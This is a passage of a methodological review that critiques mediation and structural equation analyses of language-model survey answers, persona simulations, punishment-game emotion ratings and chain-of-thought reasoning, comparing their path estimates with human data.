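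The labels that Chen and colleagues attach to these scores are generous. They call anything below 0.3 "strong alignment" and anything from 0.3 to 0.7 "moderate alignment", so a model whose six coefficients were all exactly zero would count as moderately aligned. GPT-4-turbo counts as strongly aligned without a single path that is significant at the 5% level. Six correct signs out of six is still some evidence, though less than six independent successes would be, because the three outcomes are related. (Chen and colleagues use the labels only as descriptions, and not for statistical inference.)

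At the other end, most of Qwen3-14B's score comes from a single path with a loss of 20.3. On that path, runs with more privacy concern showed more willingness to share data in future, with a coefficient of 0.56. Without it, the model's average would be 1.83, much closer to GPT-4o's, though another significant path would still have the wrong sign.

The results do support one of the study's main claims, that a model can produce human-like averages without human-like relations between the measures. GPT-3.5-turbo's averages were the closest to the human ones overall: 5.86 for privacy concern (5.84 in people), 5.67 for prosocial attitudes (5.82) and 3.12 for data sharing (2.86). But its six path coefficients were all close to zero, between −0.02 and 0.08.

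Another strength of the design is that it predicts three positive and three negative coefficients. All the items on the three questionnaires are forward-keyed, so a general tendency to give high ratings would push all six coefficients upward. This tendency therefore doesn't explain GPT-4o's pattern, because it would make the three negative signs less likely.

Chen and colleagues also found that the questionnaires do not work in the same way across the language models. Forcing the loadings to be equal across models raised chi-square from 87 to 276 for only 14 additional degrees of freedom. For instance, the loading of privacy awareness on privacy concern was 0.36 for GPT-4o and nearly 1 for Llama 3. They therefore claim only configural invariance between the models, which supports comparing the form of the SEM but not the sizes of its paths. They fitted no human data, so they could not test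 invariance between the models and people.

### When the answers barely vary

The program could not estimate the SEM for GPT-4 or DeepSeek-R1. Chen and colleagues attribute this to variance collapse, in which a model's answers are nearly constant across runs or several scales are almost perfectly correlated. In a simple regression, the coefficient is a covariance divided by the predictor's variance. If that variance is close to zero, a few chance answers can change the coefficient greatly. If two predictors are nearly identical, the program cannot separate their effects.

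A missing score does not show whether a model's attitudes and choices fit together. If a model gave the same sensible answers in every run, none of its paths could be estimated. Chen and colleagues are therefore right not to count the two missing scores as failures.

GPT-4o-mini is a borderline case, but it is safer to treat it as unestimable too. Its three measures of privacy concern had loadings above 0.99, and the estimated paths from privacy concern were 4.15, 1.23 and −1.11, which are implausible for standardized coefficients. According to the paper's appendix, the score leaves out paths without usable standardized estimates, but the published 0.864 matches the average over all six paths.

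### Earlier scores in the later prompt

After each of the three questionnaires, the researchers' software averaged the ratings for each scale and put a summary of these averages into the next prompt, rather than continuing an ordinary conversation. When a model answered the questions about data sharing, the prompt therefore differed between runs only in the averages for privacy and prosocial attitudes.

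Separate runs of the same model have no lasting differences in temperament, so if runs with more privacy concern show less willingness to share, the association must pass through the numbers in the summary. The path coefficients therefore describe how a model responds to reading that "it" scored 6.5 on privacy rather than 5.5. One advantage is that chance produces the differences between the summaries, so no persona or personality trait can confound the relation. But an effect of written scores is different from an effect of an attitude, because a model that has learned from its training text how privacy-minded people answer could produce coefficients with the expected signs by answering as a person with those scores would.

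The arrangement also fits poorly with the role of the latent variable. In a human SEM, privacy concern is supposed to influence people's choices, but the noise in their questionnaire answers is not. Here the prompt contains the averages, including their noise, but not the latent variable.

One of the study's robustness checks removed the summaries and had four of the models answer each item in a separate conversation, 50 times. Their average ratings stayed fairly stable. Chen and colleagues report only the spread and drift of those averages, not paths. Paths would have been uninformative anyway, because answers from separate conversations with fixed prompts have an expected covariance of zero. The check supports the stability of the models' averages but doesn't show where the study's paths come from.

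Changing the order of the questionnaires is more revealing:

| Model | Privacy, prosocial, sharing | Prosocial, privacy, sharing | Sharing, privacy, prosocial | Sharing, prosocial, privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.11 | 0.24 | 1.09 | 1.55 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Amazon Titan | 0.47 | 1.18 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.86 | 2.55 | 2.09 | 0.34 |
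| Mistral 7B | 2.27 | 1.26 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.91 | 1.20 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

When the questions about sharing come first, the privacy scores do not exist yet and cannot influence the answers. Any association must then come from the sharing scores influencing the later answers about attitudes, so the arrows in the SEM point from later answers to earlier ones. With this order, GPT-4o no longer showed the human-like pattern. A respondent with settled attitudes should show much the same correlations in either order, so the result suggests that the pattern depended on GPT-4o reading its attitude scores before it answered about sharing. Chen and colleagues compare the effect to priming, in which an earlier question influences the answer to a later one.

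The paper describes the effect of swapping the two attitude questionnaires as minor. That is true of the models with the best scores, but GPT-3.5-turbo's score went from 0.86 to 2.55 and Qwen3-14B's from 4.91 to 1.20. The published version also reports conflicting results for GPT-4-turbo in the swapped order, with a score of 0.22 in a table and a failed estimation in a heat map.

Scores also varied with temperature, the setting that controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. Llama 3 scored 0.00 at a temperature of 0.1, 0.23 at 0.7 and 0.58 at 1.0. The last score is not far from the 0.69 of a model with no relations. Because random choices create the differences between runs, changing the temperature also changes the sample.

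The outcome is also measured by questionnaire, although Chen and colleagues describe it as actions. One item reads "I installed an app on my mobile phone that monitors information about my movements", which no language model has done. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compared models' answers to established questionnaires with their responses to realistic user queries and found that the two gave different profiles. A model that gives data sharing low ratings may therefore still handle a user's data carelessly.

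Chen and colleagues warn against overinterpreting the paths. They use the SEM to extract directions from the answers, not to describe mechanisms inside the models, and suggest causal interventions as future work. On that reading, they have shown that a few models follow the expected directions when prompts present the attitude scores first.

### Attitudes, engagement and performance

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (August 2026) used personas and had human answers to the same questions. In 2020, during Lithuania's first lockdown, 263 employees had rated their attitudes toward change at work, their engagement and their own performance. The theory was that attitudes affect engagement, which affects performance. In the human data, the path from attitudes to engagement (a) was 0.42 and the path from engagement to performance (b) was 0.39, which gives an indirect effect of 0.16 (95% confidence interval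 0.10 to 0.24). The direct effect of attitudes on performance was 0.21.

Each of 37 language models then answered all 68 questions in the role of each of 100 of these employees. For each employee, the models received a profile with 11 facts, such as age, role, sector and how relevant the employee found the changes at work, but none of the employee's answers. In 36 of the 37 models, the indirect effect had the same sign as in people. The median effect was 0.42, more than twice the human value.

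When a model answers as a persona, the profile is a common cause of all its answers. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė showed this by switching the role in a profile between manager and non-manager. This one-word change moved attitudes, engagement and performance together, shifting the models' scores on 12 scales by about half a human standard deviation on average. The real difference between managers and other employees was similar in size, so the shift was not simply an exaggeration.

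The answers to one item, "I don't like changes", show how heavily a model may rely on such a cue. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared 30 employees with their simulated counterparts in 31 models. The simulated answers had almost no correlation with those of the real person (0.05 on average) but a strong one with the profile's rating of how relevant the changes were (−0.72). The models greatly exaggerated a weak tendency among the employees, whose own answers had a correlation of only −0.14 with that rating.

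This over-coherence appears throughout the data. The questionnaires have subscales for related but distinct things, such as vigor and absorption in work. By a common criterion, a third of the subscale pairs in the human data were too similar to count as distinct, compared with an average of 67% in the models' data. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė hypothesize that a model reads a profile as "hardworking" and answers every related item accordingly. The models also used less of the scale. The standard deviation of one respondent's answers across items averaged 0.79, compared with 1.19 in people. In a test on six models, telling them to answer with the variability of a real person raised this figure from 0.82 to 0.99 but hardly improved the overall match. Showing them three real employees' answers made almost no difference.

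Over-coherence alone can inflate an indirect effect. Suppose that a general impression of being a good employee makes all three scales correlate at r, and that no scale affects another. The usual regressions then give a = r and b = r/(1 + r), so

ab = r² / (1 + r)

The indirect effect is 0.17 if r is 0.5, about the same as in the employees, and 0.43 if r is 0.9, about the same as in the median language model. A common cause could therefore also have produced the human result, and a stronger one would be enough to produce the models' value. Five models had indirect effects between 0.69 and 1.19. An effect of 1.19 is mathematically possible only if attitudes and engagement correlate at 0.77 or more, compared with 0.42 in the employees.

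### What signs, sizes and null paths test

The sign of an indirect effect is easy to match when every scale varies with one general impression. Better attitudes, more engagement and better performance all fit the stereotype of a good employee, so nearly any model that recognizes the stereotype will produce a positive indirect effect, even if it has not learned that engagement comes between attitudes and performance.

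Matching the size of the indirect effect is a more demanding test, but the estimate is also noisy in small samples. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė calculated how far the real answers of the 100 employees in the profiles departed from those of all 263. Their score for mediation implies that the indirect effect in the smaller group was off by about 0.15. MiniMax-M3, the language model with the best overall score, came within 0.001 of the full-sample value. This is far closer than the people it was imitating, which must be partly luck. The median model's error of 0.26 is harder to attribute to chance, particularly because most models erred in the same direction.

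Null paths test whether a model produces indirect effects only where people do. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė chose seven paths whose indirect effect among the employees was below 0.10 in size and not significantly different from zero. They estimated the same paths in the pooled answers of all 37 models and counted a path as fabricated if its effect was significant and larger than 0.10.

| Path | Employees | All models pooled | Models that fabricate it alone |
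|---|---|---|---|
| Dedication → behavioral attitude to change → task performance | 0.040 | 0.126, fabricated | 10 of 37 |
| Beliefs about change → feelings about change → absorption in work | 0.092 | 0.218, fabricated | 20 of 37 |
| Feelings about change → counterproductive behavior → behavioral attitude | −0.025 | −0.032 | 6 of 37 |
| Task performance → behavioral attitude → counterproductive behavior | −0.017 | −0.111, fabricated | 14 of 37 |
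| Overall attitude → task performance → absorption in work | 0.015 | 0.075 | 17 of 37 |
| Feelings about change → task performance → behavioral attitude | 0.011 | 0.061 | 5 of 37 |
| Beliefs about change → feelings about change → task performance | 0.049 | 0.228, fabricated | 4 of 37 |

The general impression of a good employee would fail this test because it creates indirect effects almost everywhere. It would also explain why task performance has a negative effect on counterproductive behavior, but not the small negative indirect effect through counterproductive behavior, because two negative steps multiply to a positive effect.

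"Null in people" may be too strong, however, because an effect that is not significant among 263 employees could still be real and small. The pooled data contain 3,673 simulated respondents, which makes a confidence interval about 3.7 times narrower for the same amount of variation. All seven pooled effects also have the same sign as the human estimates, so the models may be exaggerating weak human relations rather than inventing new ones. But sample size cannot fully explain the difference, because each model alone had only about 100 respondents, fewer than the human sample, and the median model still fabricated two of the seven paths.

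The pooled effect in the last row of the table is the largest of the seven, but only four models fabricated that path when analyzed separately. Part of the effect may come from differences between models, such as some giving higher ratings on all three scales. The counts for separate models are therefore better evidence of how a language model answers than the headline figure of four paths out of seven.

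### Predicting real employees

If a language model has captured how attitudes and engagement relate to performance, its answers should help predict the performance of real people. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė fitted a regression to each model's simulated employees and used it to predict the self-rated performance of real ones. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions as accurate as giving everyone the average, and negative for worse ones. A regression fitted to other real employees reached 0.28. The regressions fitted to simulated employees averaged −0.14, and 20 of the 37 were below zero.

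Four models matched the human figure, but MiniMax-M3 had an R² of −0.24 despite its nearly perfect indirect effect. Both results are possible because standardized coefficients ignore the level and spread of the ratings, while the accuracy of a prediction depends on both. The models' ratings were on average about half a point lower than the employees', so a poor prediction may reflect a wrong starting level as well as a wrong relation.

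### A generator that understands nothing

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė built several simple statistical generators to put the models' scores in context. The most useful one for comparison is a Gaussian copula, which records how often people give each answer to each item and how strongly the items correlate. To create a new respondent, it draws 68 correlated random numbers and converts each into an answer, so that each answer comes up about as often as it does among people. It does not use the wording of the questions.

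Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė then gave each set of answers an overall score between 0 and 1 for its similarity to the human data, based on the distribution of answers, the correlations between items, internal consistency, the indirect effect and differences between demographic groups. The real answers of the 100 employees scored 0.89. A copula fitted to the answers of the 163 employees outside the simulated group scored 0.82. MiniMax-M3 scored 0.81, and the other 36 models scored lower.

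The comparison is somewhat unfair to the language models, since the copula is fitted to real employees' answers and the models are given only profiles. The ranking also depends on the weights. If the indirect effect and group differences are weighted more heavily, MiniMax-M3 scores 0.80 and the copula 0.70. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė accept that models add something on those two measures, and they consider simulated respondents adequate for a first guess at an effect's direction. They advise against using simulated respondents to discover causal pathways, and caution that their human evidence comes from self-reports in a single Lithuanian sample.

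For the question of shared reasoning, the copula matters mainly as a counterexample. When fitted to all 263 employees, it reproduced their indirect effect almost exactly, because it copies the correlations from which that effect is calculated. It would reproduce the null paths for the same reason. Classifiers trained to separate real from generated respondents did no better than chance with the copula, but they detected every language model almost perfectly. Yet the copula has no step at which an employee becomes engaged and then works better. A language model that passed the tests of sign, size and null paths would have matched the human correlations very well, but it could also have done so without such a step.

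## Experiments that vary the situation and measure the middle step

Researchers can set the supposed cause instead of measuring it with a questionnaire. For example, they can decide which situation a language model reads, have it rate its reaction, and then ask it to make a choice. Both the situation's effect on the rating (a) and its total effect on the choice are then causal.

If a language model gives its rating before its choice, the written choice cannot influence the rating, because the model writes from left to right. But the network's hidden state can still influence both, so interpreting the link from rating to choice (b) as causal requires assuming sequential ignorability.

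### Unfair splits, reported emotion and punishment

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,068 language model agents with 1,159 people in a game about fairness, collecting 796,100 decisions. In each round, one player divides 30 points with a second player, who has no say. The split ranges from 15:15 to 20:10 in the first player's favor. A third player, the person or agent under study, has 10 points and can spend between 0 and 9 of them to wipe out the first player's earnings. Punishing brings the third player no material gain, so researchers call it altruistic punishment. The six splits and ten costs make 60 rounds.

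Before choosing, the third player rates valence, which is how positive or negative the split makes them feel, from −100 to 100. They also rate how intense the emotion is. People click on a grid, while language models write the numbers. In the mediation diagram, the split is X, valence is M and the decision to punish is Y.

Liu and colleagues created a persona from each of the main study's 1,017 human players, with details such as age, gender and sensitivity to injustice. They gave all the personas to GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which newer models have since replaced. A persona can influence both emotion and punishment, but every agent played many rounds, so the analysis could give each agent its own baseline, which removes much of this confounding.

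The mediation analysis covers only the unfair splits. The effects below are changes in the probability of punishing when the second player's share rises by one standard deviation, or about 1.4 points:

| Group | Unfair splits punished | Total effect | Direct effect | Effect through valence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | −0.146 | −0.118 | −0.028 |
| GPT-3.5 | 92% | −0.049 | −0.046 | −0.003 |
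| o3-mini | 82% | −0.081 | 0.000 | −0.078 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98% | −0.024 | −0.019 | −0.005 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | −0.018 | −0.001 | −0.018 |

The effect through valence is statistically significant in all five groups. Less fair splits led to more negative ratings, which predicted more punishment. In people, this path accounts for about a fifth of the total effect. In the two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which write out reasoning before they answer, it accounts for nearly all of the total effect, although DeepSeek-R1's total effect is tiny.

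Such complete mediation does not show that emotion drives o3-mini's choices, since a system that decides first, like System B, could also produce it. The model could decide first here because the prompt gives the split and the cost, tells the agent to choose, and then asks for the ratings and the choice together in one line.

People seem to have had less information than the language models when they rated their feelings. According to Liu and colleagues' description of the procedure, people rated the split before they learned the cost of punishing. The ratings fit that description, since a one-standard-deviation rise in cost changed people's valence by only 0.009 standard deviations but lowered DeepSeek-V3's by 0.225. The language models' ratings are therefore partly reactions to the cost of punishing, which makes them a different mediator from the human ratings.

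The models' punishment rates also jumped between the 15:15 split and the 16:14 split, then stayed high as the splits became less fair. The instructions may have encouraged this, because they describe an equal split as possibly fair and all others as "not absolutely fair". But people received similar instructions, and their punishment rates rose more gradually.

### When the cost changes the mediated effect

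The strength of a mediated effect can depend on another variable, called a moderator. To test for this "moderated mediation", Liu and colleagues used the cost of punishing as the moderator, W, and fitted

M = aX + dW + e1

Y = c'X + gW + hXW + b₁M + b₂MW + e2

The term b₂MW lets the link between emotion and punishment vary with the cost, so the indirect effect is

a(b₁ + b₂W)

W is −1 when the cost is one standard deviation below average and +1 when it is one above. For people, a is 0.341, b₁ is −0.082 and b₂ is 0.023. The indirect effect is therefore 0.341 × (−0.105) = −0.036 at low cost and 0.341 × (−0.059) = −0.020 at high cost.

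The effect grows with cost in o3-mini, from −0.039 to −0.117, and in DeepSeek-R1, from −0.006 to −0.029. In the other two models, its size never exceeds 0.005. Liu and colleagues call the reversal "a novel mechanistic signature" and interpret it to mean that cost limits the influence of emotion in people but not in the reasoning models.

There may be a simpler explanation. The equations are linear, but the outcome is a yes-or-no choice, and a probability cannot go above 1. On the S-shaped curve that statisticians usually fit to such choices, a small change in valence changes the probability p by

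βp(1 − p)

for each unit of valence. Here β is the strength of the link before the curve converts it into a probability. The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is 0.5 and shrinks toward zero as p approaches 0 or 1. When punishing is cheap, o3-mini punishes about 93% of unfair splits, which leaves negative emotion little room to increase punishment. When it is expensive, the figure is 71%, so there is more room.

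The next table compares the change that this effect alone would produce, with the same β at every cost, with the change in the link between valence and punishment that Liu and colleagues estimated:

| Group | Probability of punishing, low to high cost | Expected change in the link | Estimated change in the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.56 to 0.24 | × 0.74 | × 0.57 |
| o3-mini | 0.93 to 0.71 | × 3.2 | × 2.9 |
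| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.97 to 0.89 | × 3.4 | × 4.7 |

This calculation is rough because it treats everyone in a group as having the same probability. But it suggests that o3-mini's growing effect needs no special mechanism, since a model that punishes nearly everything when punishment is cheap would show the same growth. In people, the link weakens more than expected, so cost may really restrain emotion. Repeating the mediation analysis with an S-shaped curve would show how much of the difference remains.

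### Asking for a report and changing what is reported

To test whether emotion causes punishment, Liu and colleagues ran the game again without asking the agents about emotion. The agents punished more when asked for emotion ratings. In people, being asked about emotion roughly doubled the odds of punishing. Liu and colleagues call the agents' result the first causal evidence that language models "translate elicited emotion into action".

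The researchers, however, varied whether they asked for a rating, not the emotion itself. Suppose a model punishes 60% of unfair splits when nobody asks about its emotions and 80% when someone does, whatever rating it then gives. Asking raises punishment by 20 percentage points, but the rating has no effect. Conversely, negative ratings could raise punishment and positive ones lower it, so that asking makes no difference on average. To measure the effect of the rating, researchers would have to ask every time and change the rating itself.

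The two prompts also differed in other ways. The version with ratings included an example answer with a valence of −33, a decision to punish, and a valence of 24 afterwards. This example matches the pattern being tested, in which bad feelings lead to punishment and punishment brings relief. The example in the version without ratings also showed a decision to punish, but no feelings. That version also instructed the agent to write only its choice, so models that do not reason first had to choose immediately. Any of these differences could have changed how often the models punished.

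If asking works by letting negative emotion influence the decision, one might expect it to have the largest effect on the models whose ratings are most closely related to their choices. The order was exactly the reverse:

| Group | Correlation of valence with punishment | Odds of punishing when asked about emotion |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | −0.73 | × 2.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.62 | × 5.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.44 | × 11 |
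| GPT-3.5 | −0.10 | × 170 |
| People | −0.19 | × 2.0 |

GPT-3.5's ratings were only weakly related to its choices, yet asking for them changed its behavior greatly. Asking may affect reasoning models less because they already consider emotion before choosing, which would fit Liu and colleagues' view. That would not explain GPT-3.5's result, which looks more like an effect of the prompt's wording or format.

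Liu and colleagues ran a control for the format, but only with people. Sixty-six people solved sums such as 10 + 40 and clicked the answers on the same grid, while 76 others rated their emotions. Both groups began with a few rounds that had no extra task. The sums did not significantly change how often people punished, but the emotion ratings increased it. This makes it less likely that the increase came from clicking on a grid or from getting used to the game.

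The direct comparison between the two groups is weaker than its p-value of 0.0004 suggests, because the test treats 1,420 decisions as independent although only 142 people made them. The control also cannot separate the effect of emotion from the effect of attention to the split. Asking people how unfair the split was might have raised punishment just as much.

None of this carries over to the language models, because entering a number can affect a person and a network for different reasons. Running the arithmetic version on the models would have been easy, and would have shown whether writing arbitrary numbers before the choice has the same effect.

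Liu and colleagues also argue that the experiment rules out the possibility that the models merely inherited the link from their training text. But a network that has learned from text how angry people behave should punish more often after writing down a negative emotion. The experiment shows that the request affects the choice, but not that an emotion-like state was already at work before the request.

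The direction of the effect in people is also less settled than the comparison suggests. In *Emotion Venting and Punishment in Public Good Experiments*, Dickinson and Masclet (2014) let people vent their emotions before deciding whether to punish members of their group, and found that venting reduced punishment. Their game differs from this one, so the results may not conflict, but punishing more after being asked about emotion is not a general human pattern that a language model could be expected to match.

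Since asking agents to rate their emotions changes their behavior, the mediated effects in the main study describe only agents that have just done so. *Survey Design, Order Effects, and Causal Mediation Analysis* describes a similar problem in human surveys, where asking about the mediator before or after the outcome can change the conclusion about mediation, even when the treatment effect stays similar. It generally recommends randomizing the order. If a language model's mediated effect were just as large when the rating came last, the written rating could not be its source.

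Some researchers do change the emotion. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026) had a language model describe an imagined scene that would make it feel an emotion such as anger, then play a gambling game. A second model rated the emotion in the scene. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang added emotion to descriptions of moral situations. Positive emotion made language models judge actions more acceptable, and negative emotion less acceptable. The added emotion reversed up to 20% of yes-or-no judgments, though more capable models were less susceptible.

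These designs identify the effect of emotional text in the prompt. Liu and colleagues point out that imposing an emotion from outside doesn't show whether a model's own reaction to a situation guides its choices. Their own experiment has the opposite limitation, since the reaction arises from the situation but the researchers don't manipulate that reaction directly.

Another approach, called steering, alters the network's internal values directly. *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (2026) distinguishes it from emotional prompts. In *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026), steering moved several models' decisions in the same direction as human decisions in a bargaining game, but its effects were weak or reversed in another game.

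A model's reported state can also have little relation to the choice that follows. In a study from Harvard's Ash Center, leading models reported feeling conflicted about ethical tradeoffs but made sweeping, decisive choices.

### Newer models in the same game

Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Socially Adaptive?*, gave the punishment game to ten language models, most of them newer. The human comparison group again had 1,017 members, with the same average age and trait scores, so it appears to be the same group. Some authors worked on both studies. These are the punishment rates over all 60 rounds, including the fair splits:

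| Group | Punishment rate |
|---|---|
| People | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% |
| GPT-5 | 33% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 83% |

Excessive punishment is therefore not a general feature of language models. Lei and colleagues suggest that moderately capable models enforce fairness rigidly and that more capable ones show restraint. Their curve explains about half of the variation, but it is based on only ten models, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came closest to the human rate despite a low score on the capability test.

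GPT-5 punished at almost the same rate as people, but its emotion ratings varied much less. Lei and colleagues measured this variation with an index that is zero when every rating falls in the same range. People scored 1.08 and GPT-5 scored 0.20. The researchers did not repeat the mediation analysis, so their results don't show whether the mediated effect or its change with cost also occurs in these models. Even if they had, the effect would be hard to estimate for any model whose ratings hardly vary.

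### Perceived unfairness in a simulated network

The ProSim project examined another possible mediator, the feeling of being treated unfairly. In *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) had agents rate their willingness to do things such as donate, volunteer and recycle, then introduced policies that treated agents unequally. Willingness fell by 25–32% when only some agents received recognition for their efforts, and by 19–23% when the same task was harder for some agents than for others.

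These declines are evidence that unequal treatment affects what the agents say they would do. To explain them, Zhou and colleagues placed 104 GPT-4o agents in a social network and exposed a randomly chosen 20% to unequal burdens. Over 30 rounds, agents saw some of their neighbors' decisions, updated their own and rated how unfairly they were being treated. Perceived unfairness rose while willingness to help fell, and agents who reported more unfairness were less willing to help. In the abstract of their 2025 preprint, Zhou and colleagues conclude that perceived unfairness mediates the effect.

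The conference version, *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2026), drops this claim from its abstract but keeps it in the introduction, and its results section still calls perceived unfairness a "key explanatory mechanism". Both versions present the same evidence, and neither reports a mediation model with separate estimates of a, b and c'.

That evidence is too weak to support the claim. If one quantity rises and another falls over the same rounds, they will be correlated even if neither affects the other. The correlation between agents is also inconclusive, because the behavior of an agent's neighbors could influence both its sense of unfairness and its willingness to help.

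The direction of influence is also a problem. According to Zhou and colleagues, an agent's decision depends on the scenario, its own previous decision and its neighbors' previous decisions. They do not list the unfairness rating. If the list is complete, the written rating cannot affect the decision, and any mediation would have to run through an unmeasured internal state.

Researchers could have used the random 20% for a better test in the first round, before the agents had influenced one another. They could have estimated how much the unequal burden raised perceived unfairness and lowered willingness to help in that group. Interpreting the link between those two answers as causal would still have required an assumption about common causes.

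Zhou and colleagues also ran the punishment game with a separate group of 104 people. Their DeepSeek-V3 agents punished unfair splits almost regardless of cost, much as in *Outraged AI*. But GPT-3.5 was among the most human-like models, whereas in *Outraged AI* it was the least human-like and punished more often when punishing cost more. The studies differed in their personas and settings, and the published ProSim version always used the model's most likely answer. Such details can evidently change the conclusion about a particular model.

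### Setting the causes and surveying the outcome

Manning, Zhu and Horton (2024) did not measure a mediator in *Automated Social Science*, so they avoided the problem of an uncontrolled one. They built an early system in which GPT-4 proposed a structural causal model of a social situation, designed an experiment to test it and played all the participants. A structural causal model is a set of equations that explicitly represent cause and effect.

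For example, the researchers entered the phrase "two people bargaining over a mug". The system chose an outcome (whether the two made a deal) and three possible causes (the buyer's budget, the seller's minimum price and the seller's emotional attachment to the mug). It varied these causes in the agents' prompts, let the agents bargain, asked them whether they had made a deal, and estimated a coefficient for each cause.

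Because the system set every cause itself, each coefficient estimates a causal effect on the simulated bargaining. A deal was more likely when the seller was less attached to the mug. But the system wrote that attachment into the seller's description, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent would become attached by itself, or the steps by which attachment affects a deal.

The system tested its other proposals in the same way, and some failed. In a simulated bail hearing, defendants who showed remorse got lower bail and defendants with long criminal records got higher bail, but the number of cases the judge had already heard made no difference. In a job interview for a lawyer, passing the bar exam mattered, but the applicant's height and the interviewer's friendliness did not.

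Manning and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to predict the coefficients without running the simulations, in which GPT-4 itself played the participants. It usually got the direction right, but it overestimated 10 of the 12 effects, and its predictions were on average 13.2 times too large. That it could predict the direction but not the size is another reason to treat matching the sign of a human path as a weak test.

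## Written reasoning as the middle step

A language model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, looks like an ideal mediator because it comes between the question and the answer, varies from run to run, and can be collected without asking the model for ratings. Some researchers count features of the text and use the counts in an SEM. Others change the text and check whether the answer changes.

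### An SEM of simulated discussion

In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) propose that reasoning models are more accurate because their reasoning resembles a discussion among several people. They gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four ordinary chat models. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to count instances of 12 behaviors in each piece of reasoning.

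Eight of the behaviors are social, such as asking and answering a question, shifting perspective, and disagreeing ("Wait, that can't be right"). Four are cognitive: verifying a result, backtracking, setting subgoals, and working backward from the goal. Gemini's counts agreed fairly well with a human rater's on a sample of the reasoning.

In the SEM, X is 1 for a reasoning model and 0 for a chat model, the S's are the social counts, the C's are the cognitive counts, and L is the logarithm of the reasoning's length:

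S_k = λ_k·X + error

C_c = φ_c·X + Σ ψ_ck·S_k + error

accuracy = βX + Σ δ_k·S_k + Σ θ_c·C_c + γL + error

The estimates also compare the models on the same problems, which removes differences in average difficulty. Multiplying the coefficients along each route gives four effects on accuracy:

| Route from model type to accuracy | Formula | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Social behaviors only | Σ λδ | 0.07 |
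| Social, then cognitive behaviors | Σ λψθ | 0.01 |
| Cognitive behaviors only | Σ φθ | about 0 |
| Direct | β | 0.253 |

The two routes through social behaviors add up to 8 percentage points out of about 33, or 24%. This fits Kim and colleagues' statement that social behaviors explain more than 20% of the advantage. (The text of their supplement gives the direct effect as 0.06 and not 0.253, but the social share would then be 57%.)

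The separate coefficients give a less tidy picture. The last column multiplies the published, rounded values:

| Social behavior | Extra occurrences in reasoning models | Change in accuracy per occurrence, in points | Product, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | 4.0 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Shifts of perspective | 3.3 | −0.6 | −2.0 |
| Conflicts of perspective | 2.8 | −0.6 | −1.7 |
| Reconciliation | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
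| Positive reactions, mostly agreement | 4.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Negative reactions | 9.2 | −0.1 | −0.9 |
| Asking for information or opinions | 3.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Giving information or opinions | 46.8 | 0.0 | between −2 and 0 |

Positive reactions alone account for more than the whole social effect. Shifts and conflicts of perspective, which are central to the idea of an internal debate, are associated with lower accuracy. A behavior can explain the reasoning models' advantage only if it is both more common in their reasoning and helps them answer correctly. A behavior can be typical of reasoning models without being associated with correct answers, so *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) measures the two properties separately.

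The coefficients may also reflect how well an attempt is going. A model tends to write "Wait, that can't be right" after a mistake and "Yes, that works" after finding a good solution. The quality of the attempt would then be a common cause of the behavior and the accuracy, so the coefficients could understate how useful conflict is and overstate how useful agreement is.

### Why model type is a poor treatment

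The study did not randomly assign models to receive reasoning training. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B each share a base model with one of the chat models, which helps the comparison, but their training may have improved their arithmetic or knowledge as well as changed their style. The other two chat models are from the Llama family and have no reasoning counterpart in the study. One has 8 billion parameters, compared with DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion, so X partly reflects differences in size and training data. The tiny p-values come from 7,738 problems (the SEM leaves out one set that was hard to grade), but the study compares only six models.

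Holding reasoning length constant causes another difficulty, because model type affects length. In the SEM, longer reasoning is associated with lower accuracy (γ = −0.134). If the SEM uses the natural logarithm of length and a reasoning model writes three times as much, the extra length lowers accuracy by about 15 points. The SEM leaves this effect out of the total, so the 33 points are an estimated advantage at equal length, not the difference in accuracy a user would see.

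### Steering and fine-tuning

Kim and colleagues also ran experiments in which they controlled the treatment. In an 8-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1, they found an internal feature that tends to be active on words like "Oh!" in conversations. They strengthened it while the model solved 1,024 puzzles in which it had to reach a target number from a few given numbers. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. When they pushed the feature in the opposite direction, accuracy fell to 23.8%.

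The total effect is causal because the model and the problems stayed the same. Kim and colleagues fitted an SEM that divides it into an indirect effect of 0.066 through cognitive behaviors and a direct effect of 0.228. That division still requires sequential ignorability, which persistence could violate because a model can check each attempt at these puzzles and try again. In the published example, the unsteered model stops after a short attempt that breaks the rules, while the steered model tries many combinations until one works.

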